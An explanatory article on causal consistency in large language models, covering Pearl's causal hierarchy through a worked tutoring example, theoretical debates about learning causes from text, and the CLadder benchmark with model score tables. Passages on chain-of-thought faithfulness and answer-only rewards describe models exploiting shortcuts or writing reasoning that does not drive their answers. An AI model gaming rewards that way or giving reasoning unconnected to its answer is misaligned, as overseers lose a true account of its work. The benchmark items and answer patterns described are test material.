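# Causal consistency of reasoning in large language models and how it varies with scale

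## What causal consistency means, with a worked example

People often ask large language models causal questions, such as whether a drug caused a recovery, what a tax would do to prices, or whether a server would have crashed without last night's update. Researchers use "causal consistency" in two senses when they study how models handle such questions. In the first, a model is causally consistent if its answers about what people observe, what would follow from an action, and what would have happened otherwise could all be true of a single causal structure. In the second, a model is causally consistent if the reasoning it writes out before answering is actually a cause of the answer. A model can have either property without the other, and there is no obvious reason for the two to change together as models get larger.

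### Structural causal models

The vocabulary for the first sense comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its basic object is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines this model by four parts: the variables under study; background variables, or noise terms, which represent everything outside the model; an equation for each variable under study, which gives its value from its direct causes and its noise; and a probability distribution over the noise. Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine the values of all the variables under study.

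A causal graph is a diagram of the same model with most of the detail thrown away. An arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, and the form of the equations is gone. (Most of the information in such a graph sits in the arrows that are absent. A missing arrow is a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another, whereas an arrow that is there commits its author to rather little.)

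Take a school, with invented numbers. Z is whether a pupil is keen, X is whether the pupil goes to after-school tutoring, and Y is whether the pupil passes the exam, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Keen pupils sign up for tutoring more often, keenness helps in the exam by itself, and tutoring helps too, so the graph has three arrows: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Half the pupils are keen. Of the keen ones 80% take tutoring, and of the others 20%. Here is one way to write the equations, with each U an independent random number between 0 and 1:

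- Z = 1 if U_Z ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0
- X = 1 if U_X ≤ 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U_Y ≤ 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.4Z, otherwise 0

In a school of a thousand pupils these equations produce, on average, the following.

| Keen (Z) | Tutored (X) | Pupils | Chance of passing | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.7 | 280 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

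### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. De Lara (2025) illustrates them with aspirin in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*. At the level of association, we can ask what the recovery rate is among people taking aspirin. At the level of intervention, we can ask what percentage would recover if doctors gave everyone aspirin. At the counterfactual level, we can ask whether Alice, who took no aspirin, would have recovered if she had taken it.

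In the school example, we can measure the association between tutoring and passing by counting pupils. Of the 500 tutored pupils, 310 pass, a rate of 0.62. Of the 500 untutored pupils, 90 pass, a rate of 0.18. The pass rate is therefore 0.44 higher among tutored pupils.

It is the wrong measure of how much tutoring helps. The right one compares the pass rate if the school tutored every pupil with the pass rate if it tutored none. Pearl writes such an intervention as do(X=x). In the equations, it replaces the line for X with X = 1 (or X = 0) and leaves the other lines alone. In the graph, it removes the arrow from Z into X, because keenness no longer affects who gets tutored. Half of the pupils are still keen, so the pass rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 with everyone tutored and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 with nobody tutored. The effect of tutoring is the difference, 0.2.

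In symbols, with the sum running over the two values of Z:

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

The observed pass rate comes from the same sum, except that the weights are P(Z=z | X=x). 80% of tutored pupils are keen, compared with 20% of untutored pupils, a difference of 0.6. Keenness adds 0.4 to any pupil's chance of passing, so 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of the observed gap is due to keenness rather than tutoring.

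So a language model that reads the description of this school and reports 0.44 as the effect of tutoring has confused seeing with doing. The slip is common enough to have its own entry in error lists: Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, name it among the derivation errors they look for in models' worked solutions. (RLVR is a training method, explained below.)

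In the school example, the confusion exaggerates a real benefit, but it can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a hospital in which some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients with a certain symptom, and only resistant patients show that symptom. Survival is 0.74 among patients who took the drug and 0.32 among those who did not. But if everybody took the drug, survival would be 0.25, compared with 0.40 if nobody did. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, and the doctors had mostly been giving it to resistant patients.

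*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes intervention questions, which typically look forward from the present situation, from counterfactual questions, which look back at events that have already happened and consider another outcome. In the same hospital, a counterfactual question is how many of the patients who died without the drug would have survived if they had taken it. The answer is about 2%. No experiment can produce that figure because nobody can go back and treat those patients, so it has to be calculated from the equations.

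### Working out a counterfactual

Suppose Ana is a keen pupil who took tutoring and passed, so Z = X = Y = 1. Would she have passed without it? *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists the three steps for answering this question, usually called abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means inferring the noise from what happened. Ana is keen and tutored, so her threshold for passing was 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. She passed, so her U_Y was between 0 and 0.7, with every value in that range equally likely. Action means replacing the equation for X with X = 0. Prediction means running the equations again with the inferred noise. Ana's threshold is now 0.5, and the chance that her U_Y is below 0.5 is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

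That probability is higher than 0.5, the pass rate the school would see if it kept keen pupils in general out of tutoring, because Ana's actual pass rules out the worst values of her noise term, and the counterfactual uses only the values that remain. The complement, about 0.29, is the probability of necessity for her case. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines this as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur.

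The noise terms matter here, although the table of probabilities was enough for seeing and doing. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, relay Beckers's demonstration that the three steps break down on a graph with probability tables and no equations. The same happens in the school example. Ana was tutored and passed, so the probability that she would have passed had she been tutored must be 1. The table instead gives 0.7, the pass rate for keen tutored pupils.

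The equations above are one of many sets that fit the table. They use a single noise term for Y whether or not the pupil gets tutoring. Suppose we replace it with four independent random numbers, one for each combination of X and Z, and the equation for Y uses only the number for the combination that occurs. Every pass rate in the table and every answer about interventions stays the same. But Ana's pass now gives information only about the number for keen tutored pupils. The number for keen untutored pupils is independent of it, so the chance that she would have passed without tutoring is 0.5.

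Another model keeps a single U_Y but has keen tutored pupils pass when it is below 0.7 and keen untutored pupils pass when it is above 0.5. This could describe pupils who do well either in groups or alone, but seldom both. The pass rates are still 0.7 and 0.5, matching the table. Ana would have passed without tutoring only if her U_Y lay between 0.5 and 0.7, which has probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Models that match every observation and every experiment on this school can put this probability anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71.

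De Lara makes the same point with a medical dose. Alice received a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5. If patients keep the same rank in health score at both doses, her score at a dose of 6 would have been about 6.9. If the ranking reverses, it would have been about 12.6. Both models match the randomised trial exactly. Bareinboim and colleagues give the starkest example, in which half of all patients recover with treatment and half recover without it. In one model, the treatment has no effect on anyone. In the other, half of the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. If a treated patient died, that patient would have died without treatment too under the first model, but would certainly have lived under the second.

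Researchers disagree about how to respond to this. De Lara calls the counterfactual assumption an arbitrary choice that no data could refute, and notes that Dawid dismissed counterfactual statements as "metaphysical" in 2000 and wanted causal analysis to stop at interventions. De Lara would keep these statements, since ideas like harm and individual fairness depend on them, and asks only that analysts state the choice openly. Pearl writes in his note *3 layer causal hierarchy* that computing a counterfactual probability requires structural equations, or known properties of them.

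Galhotra and Halpern suggest that separate, independent noise for each setting of the causes is appropriate when those causes are all observable and nothing else affects the outcome. It is inappropriate when a hidden factor affects the outcome under several settings at once. In the school example, a talent for mathematics would be such a factor, because Ana has it with or without tutoring, and the answer should then be closer to 0.71. If all that remains is luck on the day, and that luck would have been drawn afresh in a different autumn, 0.5 is defensible.

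A test question that supplies only the table and asks about Ana has no single right answer, so a language model that answers 0.71 when the examiner expects 0.5 has made no error in causal reasoning. The question has to state the assumption. Lu and colleagues generate their questions with a separate noise variable for each setting of a variable's causes, so under their method the answer for Ana would be 0.5. Other researchers avoid the problem by using questions that involve no randomness. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, ask whether a whole number would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3. The answer depends only on whether the number is even, which is fixed once the number is given.

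### Accuracy and consistency across answers

A language model's answers are accurate if they match the truth, and consistent with one another if they could all be true of one causal model. If a language model gives the school's pass rate as 0.5 with everyone tutored and 0.3 with nobody tutored, those answers imply that the effect of tutoring is 0.2. If it then gives the effect as 0.44, its answers are inconsistent, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer to any of the three questions.

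Some constraints link quantities at different levels. If tutoring never turns a pass into a fail (a condition called monotonicity), González and Nori give the probability of necessity as the overall pass rate minus the pass rate if nobody were tutored, divided by the share of pupils who were both tutored and passed. For a tutored pupil at the school who passed and whose keenness is unknown, that is (0.40 − 0.30)/0.31, or about 0.32. If a model's answers include those three inputs and imply that tutoring never hurts, its answer to the counterfactual must also be about 0.32 to be consistent.

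Suppose a language model makes the seeing-for-doing mistake in every answer. It gives a pass rate of 0.62 with everyone tutored and 0.18 with nobody tutored, and an effect of 0.44. These answers are consistent with each other, and they would all be true in a causal model where the arrow between Z and X is reversed, so that tutoring makes pupils keen. That causal model generates the same table, and in it the effect of tutoring is 0.44 because part of the benefit comes through keenness. (Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models, with identical data and different graphs, to show that observations alone do not determine what an intervention would do.) In the question, however, keenness comes before tutoring, so the language model's answers are wrong even though they are consistent.

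*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük et al., 2025) calls a model that shows this pattern an "invalid-consistent" reasoner. Such a model has internal consistency, meaning its answers agree with each other, but lacks external validity, meaning agreement with the truth. In the paper's simplest example, a model wrongly denies that 12 is divisible by both 2 and 3 and, consistent with that error, also denies that 12 is divisible by 6.

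Perfect accuracy guarantees consistency, at least where the truth is a single causal model. Middling accuracy does not, and scoring different kinds of question separately can hide whether a model is consistent. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about necessity. Suppose a hundred pupils, like Ana, were tutored and passed. To judge whether a pupil needed tutoring to pass, a model must be right about both what happened and what would have happened without tutoring. Suppose also that one model gets both right for the same fifty pupils and both wrong for the rest, while another gets the facts right for fifty and the counterfactuals right for the other fifty. Both models score 50% on facts and 50% on counterfactuals, but the first judges necessity correctly for fifty pupils and the second for none.

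Hüyük and colleagues call this coordination between factual and counterfactual answers "causal consistency". Their inconsistency rates score the pair of answers against the truth, so a model whose answers fit together but are wrong still does badly. This makes the rates closer to a measure of joint accuracy than the name suggests. *Nuance Matters* (2024) coins a narrower term, "causal epistemic consistency", for a model's self-consistency in telling apart finely graded intermediates in causal reasoning.

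### Dependence on written reasoning

The second sense of causal consistency involves a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer. In the school example, this text might contain the two weighted averages and the subtraction. It may not show how the model got to 0.2, though readers naturally assume it does, because the model could reach the answer another way and write plausible working to go with it.

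In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (also titled *Causal Consistency Regularization*), Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) start from the idea that a model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer when the reasoning is broken. In their example, they change an arithmetic step that leads to 12 into "20 + 8 = 12". An ordinary model still answers 12, while a model they trained to be sensitive to its own reasoning answers 28. Dependence on written reasoning is the degree to which such changes to the text change the answer.

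This is an intervention in the sense above, and the graph is the school's graph with new labels. The question (Z) influences the reasoning text (X) and also directly influences the answer (Y), and we want to know how strongly the text influences the answer. Easy questions tend to produce both good reasoning and right answers, so finding the two together is weak evidence that the answer depends on the text, just as 0.44 was a poor estimate of the effect of tutoring. Measuring that dependence requires altering the text.

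Suppose a model has correctly written out the effect of tutoring, and an experimenter replaces the weights of one half with 0.8 and 0.2, so that the working now leads to 0.62 and 0.18. If the model's answer changes from 0.2 to 0.44, it was using the text. If the answer stays at 0.2, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have detected and corrected the error. The final answer alone does not distinguish these cases.

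Causal consistency does not measure whether the reasoning is correct. If a model writes down the formula for seeing, follows it and reports 0.44, the answer is wrong but depends completely on the reasoning. The correct answer, 0.2, does not depend on the reasoning at all if the model settles on it first and adds the reasoning afterwards.

### Model size and two kinds of training

Model size means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. Lu and colleagues compare versions of one model family with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Companies often keep the size of their commercial models secret. Size is distinct from how recent a model is and how much computation went into training it, although in practice newer models tend to be larger and trained with more computation.

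Researchers trying to improve a model's causal reasoning mostly train it further, in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers or worked solutions. In Lu and colleagues' main experiments, the model learns to state the correct probabilities directly, with no reasoning text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards it when a program confirms that the final answer is correct. Lu and colleagues give four fifths of the reward for an answer within 0.01 of the computed one and the rest for correct formatting.

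That reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. Akter and colleagues argue that training on final answers alone encourages shortcuts, which are surface patterns that predict the right answer without the reasoning a test is supposed to measure. The school example allows such a shortcut because tutoring happens to add 0.2 for both keen pupils and the others. A model could skip the averaging, subtract 0.5 from 0.7 in the first two rows of the table, and still get the full reward.

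## What theory says about learning causes from text

Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, and during that training they run no experiments and take no actions. Pearl has argued that such a system cannot get beyond the level of association, whatever it optimises, as long as it makes "no reference to the world outside the data". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote this passage to dispute it in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Pearl's claim rests on a theorem that is correct but covers a narrower situation than a language model's.

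### The causal hierarchy theorem

Suppose an analyst has the school's table of keenness, tutoring and exam results, with so many pupils that sampling error is negligible. Three different causal models produce exactly this table. Tutoring has an effect of 0.2 in the equations that generated the table and 0.44 in the model where tutoring makes pupils keen. It has no effect in the third model, where every pupil draws a lottery ticket at birth that fixes all three variables: 28% of the tickets read "keen, tutored, pass", 12% read "keen, tutored, fail", and so on for the rest of the table.

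Bareinboim and colleagues use the lottery construction to prove that for any structural causal model, there is another that matches it on every observation but differs on some intervention. Knowing the result of every intervention is also almost never enough to determine every counterfactual. There are exceptions, such as a model in which X is a fair coin and Y always copies X, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over causal models has probability zero of being one.

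By the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level leave some answers at the next level undetermined. Answering a question therefore requires knowledge from its own level or a higher one. Neither more data from the lower level nor more computation helps. The proof assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

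Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, and much of their field studies which extra assumptions allow it. In the school example, it is enough to assume that keenness comes before tutoring and that nothing else affects both tutoring and the exam. The table then yields 0.2. An analyst cannot get these assumptions from the table, but a language model may well have read a sentence that states them.

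Two sets of variables are in play here, and it is easy to run them together. When a model learns to predict words, the variables are words, and the model has only observations of them. The theorem does rule out working out, from those observations alone, how the text would change if somebody intervened on the way people write. But users ask about tutoring, and text about tutoring contains reports of trials, descriptions of mechanisms and flat assertions that it raises marks. Those are intervention-level facts about schools, even if they reach the model as strings of words. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) adds that the patterns in scientific text follow real causal structure because the writers understand that structure. (Some writers, of course, do not.)

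### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem and base their account of language models on it. For example, a researcher can infer from measurements in many places that altitude affects temperature, but anyone can also read this on Wikipedia. In their view, learning it from the measurements amounts to understanding, while reading it gives only knowledge. Language models learn from text, some of it false, which would explain why their causal answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

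"Causal Parrots" defines a "meta" structural causal model as one whose ordinary observations contain answers to intervention questions about another model. For example, countries' chocolate consumption correlates with their number of Nobel laureates, and a simple model could have wealth drive both. In this model, each country gets three fair coin tosses, one each for wealth, chocolate and laureates. A country has high chocolate consumption if the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and many laureates if the wealth and laureate coins both do. The probability that a country has many laureates is then 1/4. It rises to 1/2 among countries with high chocolate consumption, because they are all wealthy, but making a country eat more chocolate leaves it at 1/4. A second model has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of the first, and an encyclopedia is roughly a large collection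 of such variables. Anyone who observes this variable can see that the graph has no arrow from chocolate to laureates, and so can predict the result of the intervention without performing it.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training text and giving that fact as the answer minimised its training error. They concede that they probably can't prove this, because a proof would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the text.

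Zečević and colleagues' argument leaves unclear what counts as a fact. Some of their test questions are chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", with up to ten variables. Training text may never have mentioned a particular chain of letters, but plenty of it conveys that causes chain together. If applying that general rule to new letters is recital, then so is a student's use of a textbook formula on a new problem. The condition about training error doesn't distinguish recital from reasoning, because a general procedure for causal questions could reduce the error at least as much as a store of separate facts. Zečević and colleagues also cite the hierarchy theorem as a reason why language models cannot be causal. This is hard to reconcile with their own loophole, since a system that reads intervention-level facts has more than lower-level data.

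Their experiments used early models and few questions. On 20 chain questions, GPT-3 scored 45% and GPT-4 scored 100%. They suspected that GPT-4 had trained on the questions, which were already online, though they called this speculation. They also wrote short chains about rising seas and melting poles, and others about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got 3 of the 5 real-world questions right and none of the 6 invented ones, whereas GPT-4 got 4 of 5 and all 6. They found no significant effect of the names for any model, but were unlikely to find one with so few questions. Still, stored facts about the invented things can hardly explain GPT-4's six correct answers.

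### Learning to experiment by reading

Lampinen and colleagues reply to an earlier statement of the parrots argument by distinguishing passive data from observational data. Someone who reads a trial report receives the data passively, but the data still come from an experiment. Reading might also teach how to run experiments, as well as what they found.

The formal argument starts with a record of an expert working on many different causal systems. On each one, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the findings to reach a goal. The expert experiments the same way each time, so a learner that imitates the record well will run the same kind of experiments on an unfamiliar system. The results give the learner all the information it needs to pursue the goal, so it can in principle succeed.

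To test this, they trained an agent purely by imitation on systems of five variables, A to E, leaving out every system in which D affects E, even indirectly. They then let the agent act on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best policy more closely than they matched simple rules of thumb or correlations. They also tried Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined a reward. The four examples in the prompt covered only two of these features, and Chinchilla was tested on the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

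The argument assumes demonstrations of experiments on varied systems, a learner that generalises from them, and a chance to intervene at test time. Language models' training text plausibly includes such demonstrations, in scientific papers and people's accounts of debugging. Whether the models generalise from them is an empirical question, and the systems in these tests were small, had no loops and allowed only a few actions. A model cannot intervene when someone asks it a question about a school and expects only a number in reply. Lampinen and colleagues found that observing was not enough and that their agents had to intervene. Their result therefore supports the argument much more strongly for models that act, through tools or in a dialogue, than for models that only answer exam questions.

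Pietsch (2026) draws a closer parallel with experiment in *Words as Difference Makers*. On his account, a model trained on text from many contexts learns which words make a difference to what follows, much as an experimenter learns by varying one circumstance at a time. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because experimenters choose what to vary, whereas text varies for its writers' own reasons, and those reasons can confound a comparison as keenness did in the tutoring example.

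There is also some evidence that training on experimental data does not always help models infer causal effects from observations. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on numerical records from artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden factor made X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raises Y. Xun increased the share of experimental samples in training from none to all, but the models got no better at judging the direction of the effect from prompts containing only observations. This is unsurprising given the hierarchy theorem, because such prompts do not contain enough information to determine the direction.

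When prompts mixed two observations with two experimental results, a model got the direction backwards in 19 of 50 worlds. A model trained on and prompted with experimental results alone did so in 4, about as many as sampling noise would produce. When Xun deleted the observations from the mixed prompts, the first model got 7 of 9 worlds right. It could use experimental results, but correlations in the prompt overrode that ability.

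### What robust behaviour requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from an agent's performance rather than its training data. They ask what the agent must know if it does well under enough changes of circumstance.

The agent makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on the state of its environment. The environment then changes through "local interventions", which reset a variable without using the value of any other variable (by fixing it, shifting it or flipping yes to no), or through random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has happened but cannot retrain. Its regret is the difference between the expected payoff of the best possible decision and that of its own.

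If the regret is zero under all such changes, then for almost all environments the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff. If the regret is small, the decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack the weakest arrows and has errors that shrink in proportion to the regret. Conversely, a causal model is enough to work out good decisions under all these changes.

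The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. At the school, let an agent bet on whether a random pupil will pass, for a payoff of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The head closes the tutoring programme and gives a randomly chosen fraction q of the pupils an automatic pass. The chance of a pass is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.3

and the best bet switches from "fail" to "pass" when q exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Anyone who sees the agent switch there can solve for 0.3, the pass rate with nobody tutored. An agent that confused seeing with doing would put 0.18 in place of 0.3 and switch at about 0.39. At q = 0.35 it would still bet on "fail" and win with probability 0.455, when it could have had 0.545. With enough different changes, the only way to avoid every loss of this sort is to have the right numbers.

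This does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, since intervention-level competence goes in and an intervention-level model comes out. Counterfactuals such as Ana's remain open.

Language models easily meet some of the assumptions, such as the requirement that the best decision depend on the environment, which it nearly always does. Another assumption is that the decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. This holds for answering a question but not for running a company's servers. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

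The demanding assumption is robustness, which has to hold for interventions on every relevant variable. This would be hard to establish for a language model across all the subjects people ask about. By the same reasoning, a model that is robust to only some changes has only part of a causal model. An incentive to learn causes also does not guarantee that an agent can learn them. Richens and Everitt stress that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot be robust.

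"Learned" here also means only that an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. An enormous table listing the right decision for every change would meet that definition, so Zečević and colleagues could accept the theorem and still keep their distinction between knowing and understanding. Richens and Everitt cite one case that looks like more than a table. A network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. However, Othello, unlike a school, has fixed and simple rules.

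### The dispute over causal confusion

A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes the pessimistic case in terms of prediction. The post, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, argues against the idea that more data, more computation and larger models, with simple predictive training, are enough for general competence. The term "causal confusion" comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), who found that a system trained to imitate an expert can do worse when it has access to more information.

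Suppose someone wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny, and a model sees the shorts and the ice cream but not the weather. On days with shorts, the chance of ice cream is 0.9 in sunshine and 0.25 without it. The model's best single prediction is an average of the two that depends on the climate where the data came from. It is 0.77 if the sun shone on 80% of those days and 0.38 if it shone on 20%. Data from more places only changes this average. A model meant to sell ice cream might even recommend wearing shorts. The post concludes that larger static datasets will not fix the problem, and that it will appear when people use predictive models to act, because a model's own actions create situations that its training data lacked.

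Commenters replied that text is full of statements about causes, both general and particular, and that people also learn most of their science from books. The post's writers agreed that models would learn to imitate such statements, but doubted that they would learn to reason with them "robustly". Another commenter argued that compression favors the true causal structure. A false link from shorts to ice cream is a shallow pattern, and keeping it in place of the true structure becomes less efficient as a model absorbs more about shorts, sun and ice cream, so scale should eliminate it. Someone else pointed out that a neural network can guess at a hidden variable. The reply was that it can, but that without experiments or labels for where each record came from, it cannot determine which guess is right.

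The strength of the argument depends largely on whether people write about the confounder. Weather is a poor example for a language model, since people mention it constantly. The argument is stronger when a text rarely mentions what influenced it, such as a doctor's reason for writing up one patient and not another. The argument also assumes that training is static. A comment under *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* attributes the problem to static training, because the model learns to predict a fixed dataset and later has to understand the consequences of its own actions. Developers now commonly follow the initial training with reinforcement learning, in which models act. The post leaves open whether such training would remove the confusion.

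### What each account predicts as models grow

These writers make no predictions about unfamiliar names, but their accounts imply different ones. If we replace keenness, tutoring and passing in the school question with Zib, Quav and Morl but keep every number and arrow, the effect is still 0.2. The renaming gap is a model's accuracy on questions with ordinary names minus its accuracy on the same questions with placeholder names.

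If models succeed by recall, larger models should score higher on ordinary questions because they have stored more causal statements. They have stored nothing about Quavs, so their scores on placeholder questions should lag behind, and the gap should persist or even widen as models grow. Zečević and colleagues expect a fine-tuned model to recite what it saw in fine-tuning, so further training should help mainly on questions that resemble the new training data.

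If models instead learn causal structure and how to compute with it, names should matter less as models improve, and the gap between scores on ordinary questions and on questions with placeholder names should shrink. Richens and Everitt's theorem is consistent with this prediction but doesn't imply it, because renaming variables is not an intervention and is not among the changes they consider. A shrinking gap would not be enough to show that models learn causal structure. Once scores on ordinary questions reach 100%, any further gain on placeholder questions narrows the gap. The gap could also shrink for a model that only recites its training text, if that text came to include thousands of exercises about Zibs and Quavs. To count as evidence of causal learning, placeholder scores would have to rise on problems unlike those exercises.

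Size could also matter because a model may need to reach a threshold of competence before extra training on causal problems teaches it much beyond shortcuts. The forum post comes closest to this idea when it suggests that a model might show a "sudden leap" in competence if fine-tuning cleared up its confusion. One commenter expected larger models to need less additional training signal to get good at causality. That need could decline smoothly with size and still look like a threshold if every model were given the same small amount of training.

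The measured trends are uneven enough to be consistent with all three accounts. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) found that larger models were better at inferring from counterfactuals that a causal relation was absent, but not at inferring that one was present. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports modest gains from 2 to 4 billion parameters and more noticeable ones at 8 billion. To establish a threshold, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on increasing amounts of the same problems and see whether the small ones ever catch up.

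## Question sets with answers computed from a causal model

To tell whether a language model recites causal facts or works with causal structure, researchers need questions that its training text can't have answered and answers that nobody disputes. One way to get both is to write a program that makes up a causal model, computes an answer from it and puts the question into English. The best-known example is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. The best scores on it have since risen from a little above chance to about 95%, but it is not obvious what the rise means.

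### How CLadder builds a question

The program picks a causal graph, a type of question and a story that gives the variables their names. It fills in the probabilities, and a solver that follows Pearl's rules computes the answer. Templates then put the graph, some of the numbers and the question into words. Every answer is yes or no. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, uses a published set of 10,112 questions, of which 3,160 are about association, 3,160 about intervention and 3,792 about counterfactuals. (Some of them swap in invented names or absurd causes.)

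In one question, talent and hard work both directly affect admission to elite institutions, and the correlation between them is −0.66 among admitted students. Does talent affect hard work among those students?

The graph is talent → admission ← effort. No chain of arrows leads from talent to effort, so making a student more talented would not change how hard the student works, and the answer is no. The correlation comes from looking only at students who got in. Suppose half of all applicants are talented, half work hard, the two qualities are independent, and the institution takes everyone who has at least one. Out of 100 applicants, it takes 25 with both, 25 with talent only and 25 with effort only. Half of the talented students admitted work hard, while all of the untalented ones do, so the correlation is −0.5. Admission here is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Inferring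 causation from such a correlation is called collider bias.

That question can detect a model that mistakes an observed difference for a causal effect, but many yes/no questions can't. Asked whether tutoring would raise the school's pass rate, a model that wrongly puts the effect at 0.44 answers yes, and so does a model that correctly puts it at 0.2. This mistake produces a wrong answer only when the observed difference and the real effect have opposite signs, as with the hospital drug that seemed to save lives.

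GPT-4 scored 62.03% in the original tests, where guessing would score 50%. A prompt called CausalCoT, which guides the model through the steps of a formal causal calculation, raised this to 70.40%. Vamosi later tested two open models with 32 billion parameters that write out long reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 scored 84.16% and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.03%. Both did much worse on counterfactuals (71.53% and 67.94%) than on association (93.77% and 90.67%). Three graduate students scored 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions.

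Early evidence suggested that the form of a question affects accuracy. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to CLadder questions telling the model to suppose that one of the stated facts were different. Accuracy fell by about 20%, even for the best GPT, Llama and Phi models tested, while irrelevant extra sentences lowered it less. The added supposition also makes a question longer to solve, which could explain some of the drop, but on school arithmetic problems such changes lowered accuracy even among questions with equal numbers of steps. The models could have partly learned the usual form of a question, or they could have difficulty revising a stated fact.

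### What surface patterns can achieve

Generating new questions with a program protects a test against models that have memorised the old ones, but not against models that have learned patterns in the program's output. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions of ten types and found many such patterns.

The question about talent and effort is the clearest case, because the program ignores both the graph and the correlation when it sets the answer. The answer is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether one thing does *not* affect the other. For questions about the average effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the right answer, even when the text contains seven. In the "easy" part of the published data,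 the effects in the stories run in consistent directions, so recognising the story is often enough to answer correctly.

(The comparison of two probabilities is a shortcut only some of the time. When nothing confounds the cause and the effect, it is the correct calculation.)

To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the question's length, the first, second and last probabilities, some comparisons and products of these, and whether certain words and phrases appeared. Without access to the graph, it reached 87% accuracy on questions outside its training sample. A second forest, which used a numerical summary of the text from an older language model, reached 76%.

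Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, which had scored 52% to 64% before training. They trained the models on public CLadder questions and rewarded only the correct yes or no, with no written working. All four models passed 80% on the new questions after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The small models improved about as fast as the large one, which the researchers take as a sign that all of them were learning something superficial. The learning curves alone don't establish this, since models of different sizes might also learn a real but simple procedure at similar rates. Still, a model that has to answer without any working is more likely to rely on a pattern than on a long calculation.

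CLadder questions have been in public repositories since 2023, and more than 20 other evaluations have used them. Recent commercial models may well have trained on some of them, and because outsiders cannot check, the trend over time is hard to interpret. The scores below are percentages on Clarke and colleagues' new questions, with the models roughly in order of release.

| Model | Without reasoning | With medium reasoning |
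|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5 | |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | |
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.8 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 66.7 | |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 84.4 | 93.5 |

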